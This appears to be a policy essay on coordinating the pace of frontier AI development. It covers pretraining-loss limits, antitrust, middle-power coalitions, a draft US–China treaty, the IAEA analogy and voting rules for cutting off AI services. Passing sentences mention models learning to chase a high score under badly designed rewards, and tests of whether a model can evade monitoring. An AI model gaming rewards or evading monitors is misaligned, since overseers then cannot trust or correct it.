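*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but objects that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

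| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the strongest of the four. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score.

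Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weak on this measure. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other pacing proposals.

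Kaplan's examples may understate how informative loss is now. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all progress came from later stages of training, but has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3. A limit on loss would therefore restrict more of today's progress than it would have in 2024. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability benchmarks and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

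All of these need someone to verify the figures. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power, and calls for embedded evaluators to monitor them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little rivals might learn this way. METR, an independent evaluator, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

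thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that written risk reports would help much, because a company that wanted to mislead its auditors could write one that satisfied the rules.

### Antitrust limits on company agreements

US competition law may forbid companies from agreeing to slow down AI development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors that only restricts output as illegal without examining its effects, but if the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight expects that no safety argument would save an agreement that a court considered a bare restriction on output. The Supreme Court rejected such an argument in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive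 bidding as a way to protect public safety.

Companies would be in a more defensible position if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. But that would remove the mutual promise that makes pacing attractive to a company afraid of falling behind.

Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own but say the companies made an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs' evidence includes the public replies to Amodei and a July statement signed by senior employees. Executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily agreed to act on it, so the plaintiffs may need stronger evidence.

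*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging". The charge is that established companies want rules that keep newcomers out. A common ceiling on capability would instead let weaker developers catch up with the leaders. But large companies could more easily afford evaluators and monitoring, so the suspicion has some basis.

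Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) lists, among the positions it puts up for debate, that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. Altman has also said that companies need not wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The same article quotes the state newspaper China Daily's objection that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Moonshot and Alibaba could keep training while the American companies waited.

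### Coalitions of middle powers

Governments can make agreements that would be illegal between companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty "middle powers", including the European Union. These jurisdictions have no leading model developer but matter as markets or sources of rules. Sixteen of them had provisions in at least three of four areas, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models, and almost every testing body lacked the power to act on its findings. A coalition of these governments could agree that a model was dangerous but have no legal means of stopping it.

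According to Schwab and colleagues, the analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers cannot constrain leading developers and should focus on how people use AI in their own countries. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and the US government will not let foreign rules bind American companies. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, expect serious coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis.

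Access to a large market might still give these governments some influence. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice may apply its safety measures worldwide, because making a separate version of a model for each market would be expensive. Sceptics reply that a developer can sell one model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe, but the code's safety measures apply to the model itself.

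Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, sees another role for South Korea, Singapore and India, "technological swing states" with technical capacity and ties to both the United States and China. Neither power can verify the other's AI capabilities or promises, so a third country that both trusted could certify and audit them. Swing states keep that position by delaying commitments, aligning with each power only on some issues, and translating between the two powers' rules.

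A broker has influence only as long as both sides want a broker. Singapore was subject to the November licence requirement on AI chips despite its good relations with Washington. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that even a respected auditor can report only what the company it is auditing lets it see.

Control over hardware gives some middle powers much more to bargain with. American developers, for example, depend on South Korean memory and on scanners from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could agree that none of them would join a new cut-off unless three of the four approved, and that they would respond together if an outsider cut one of them off. They could check compliance by sharing licensing records.

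But the United States could retaliate by withholding the components that ASML needs, and South Korea would hurt its own memory makers by cutting off their customers. Such a coalition might deter anyone from cutting off one of its members, but it would have far more trouble forcing the United States to change its AI policy. A member that received a better offer could also leave, much as the United Arab Emirates negotiated its own terms for chips.

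### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most complete plan for joint control, a draft treaty that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people use existing models. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with current methods.

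An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could admit other powerful states later, but the drafters want few parties to have a say in changing the terms, so that the council can act quickly.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller ones freely. These limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, so most would have fallen below the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, which is a hundred times higher than the treaty's.

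Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would pass the lower threshold in nine days but need two and a half years to reach the upper one. That margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today in about 100 days. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though its drafters regret this.

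To check compliance, member states would trace chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. To monitor research, officials would interview the people able to do it, and the drafters estimate there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

Under the plan, a state that refused to join would not be allowed to own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Members would stop exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to it, then impose sanctions, and as a last step could act to disrupt its projects. Members would jointly apply to outsiders the controls that governments now use against each other.

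Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, could leak secrets to inspectors and would create tools that an authoritarian government could misuse. They argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The strength of that argument depends on how likely superintelligence is, and governments disagree with them about that. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Amodei takes the danger seriously but considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency.

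### When joint restraint would come too late

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make such a treaty impossible even if governments later wanted one. Barnett, who also helped to draft the treaty, rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. These are continued progress in training methods, new kinds of AI that need far less computing, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can run and copy itself without human help.

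Training is the most important stage to control because a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. If governments waited until a dangerous model existed, they would have to monitor even small clusters of chips.

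Six more developments would be hard to reverse, including a large stock of untracked chips and a more dispersed chip industry. Barnett considers the remaining four reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

Barnett recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated and having smaller users rent computing instead of buying chips. Both steps would make joint monitoring easier, but they would also strengthen the control points that governments now use on their own. A country that builds its own chips to escape American controls makes a later treaty harder to enforce. Barnett favours export controls on chipmaking machines to slow such efforts, though these controls also give China more reason to develop a separate supply chain.

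Barnett also warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and so advises governments to act early. That argument supports steps that impose little burden, such as tracking chips, better than it supports a ban, because governments could bear the burdens of a ban decades before they needed one.

### The nuclear agency as a model

People who want an international AI body often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its board of 35 governments can rule by majority vote that a state is in breach, and no member has a veto. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Security Council decides on any punishment, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions.

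Chips resemble enriched uranium in that they are scarce and expensive, few facilities can make them, and using them in large numbers takes a lot of power. Critics point out that model weights are nothing like uranium, because anyone who has one copy can make more. Inspectors can confirm that a country's enriched uranium has not gone into a bomb by accounting for all of it, but after counting every chip in a data centre they would still have to find out what the chips are doing. Private companies also own most of the chips and models, and inspections would expose their commercial secrets to inspectors from rival countries.

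The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the advantage of the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons first, letting them keep their weapons while barring all other members from having any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, the treaty has 191 parties, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected in the 1960s. Scher and colleagues use the treaty as evidence that governments can agree to such terms, but acknowledge that it does not prove the terms would work for AI.

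| Design | Who decides | What they decide | Who checks | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's common limits | Each company for itself | How far to train before monitoring improves | Not settled | No formal penalty |
| Coalition of hardware states (hypothetical) | Three of four governments | Whether to join a cut-off | Members, from shared licensing records | Loss of the others' support |
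| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Council led by the United States and China | Limits on training, chips and research | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Loss of chips, sanctions, disruption of projects |
| IAEA | Board of 35 governments | Whether a state has broken its nuclear commitments | The agency's inspectors | Report to the Security Council |

### How the voting rule changes the risks

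Suppose three holders must decide whether to cut off an AI service. Each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a safe service for a dangerous one and an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous one. With these made-up figures, the rule for stopping the service matters more than any one holder's accuracy.

| Rule for a cut-off | A safe service is stopped | A dangerous service keeps running | A dangerous service keeps running if one holder always refuses to stop it |
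|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop it | 27.1% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 10.4% | 36% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 48.8% | 100% |

If any one of three holders can stop the service, wrongful cut-offs are common, as the unilateralist's curse predicts, but no holder can block the shutdown of a dangerous service. If all three must agree, wrongful cut-offs almost disappear, but a holder that profits from the service can block a shutdown forever. Requiring two of the three to agree limits both risks. It also limits the damage from a holder that always votes to stop, perhaps because the service belongs to a rival. With one such holder, a safe service would be stopped 19% of the time under the two-of-three rule, compared with 100% if any one holder could stop it.

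Holders could use different rules at different stages. For example, any one holder could suspend a service for a week, but extending the suspension would require two votes. A safe service would still face a 27.1% chance of a short interruption, but only a 2.8% chance of a longer one. The chance of a longer interruption would probably be lower still if the holders used the week to test the service.

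These figures assume that the three holders judge independently. If all three relied on one testing body with the same error rates, they would stop a safe service 10% of the time under every rule, so voting would not make their decisions more accurate. The figures also assume that an outvoted holder complies. The United States could lose a vote two to one and still send an is-informed letter, unless it had given up that power in law.

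A council with only two members must either let each one stop the service alone or require both to agree to stop it. The treaty's Executive Council would face this choice at the start, when its members would be the United States and China. A third member would have the deciding vote whenever those two disagreed, so both would care a great deal about who it was.

### The case for keeping control divided

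All of these designs concentrate power. A company or government that wanted to abuse that power would have to capture only a single coordinator, instead of winning over several holders with different interests. A body that could switch off chips worldwide would attract lobbyists, spies and governments that wanted to silence critics.

A coordinator's mistakes would also have much larger effects. Programmers who lost Fable in June could switch to other models. If an international body had applied the same standard to every developer, those programmers would have had nothing comparable to use.

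The founders of a coalition or international body can also write rules that preserve their own advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, but would give up its own bombs only after controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to stop its programme while only the United States had bombs. China Daily made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan, comparing it to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing who was invited.

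Divided control has sometimes restrained the governments and companies that share it. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule after China restricted rare earth exports, and the International Criminal Court replaced Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. OpenAI supplied the Pentagon when Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms. Whether this was a useful check depends on whether one thinks Anthropic's limits on military use were right.

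The political economist Elinor Ostrom developed a theory that supports this argument. In polycentric governance, many decision-making bodies act independently but take account of each other. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities. Small and medium-sized departments patrolled similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but it made sense for them to share crime laboratories. Applied to AI, her findings would favour sharing expensive technical work, such as model testing or a chip registry, and leaving decisions about access to separate governments and companies.

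In her later work on fisheries, forests and irrigation, Ostrom found that communities could manage a shared resource without a central authority. But the users usually knew each other, watched each other and could punish a first offence lightly. Chip smugglers hide their trade, and there are few light penalties that the US or Chinese government would accept from the other.

Robert Keohane and David Victor made a related argument about climate policy in 2011. They thought a regime complex, a loose set of partly overlapping agreements with no overall authority, could adapt better than a single treaty when interests differed and knowledge was changing. Governments could act on one issue without waiting to agree on all of them. Keohane and Victor also warned that a poorly designed complex could produce confusion and gridlock. AI already has the beginnings of a regime complex in Wassenaar, Pax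 Silica and the network of testing bodies, but none of these restrains a holder that wants to cut off supply.

Defenders of joint control reply that a check is useful only if someone can reverse a bad decision. China's rare earths gave it the leverage to make Washington reconsider the Affiliates Rule, but a hospital that loses access to a model has nothing to bargain with. Only the Commerce Department or a court could have restored Fable. Nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are public.

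This reply is strongest for steps that nobody can undo, and much weaker for suspending a hosted model or refusing to ship chips. It also applies to the coordinator. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions they propose only after alignment research had succeeded for years and experts agreed on its methods. If the United States and China each had a veto on the council, either could keep a mistaken ban in force, and the other could escape it only by leaving the treaty.
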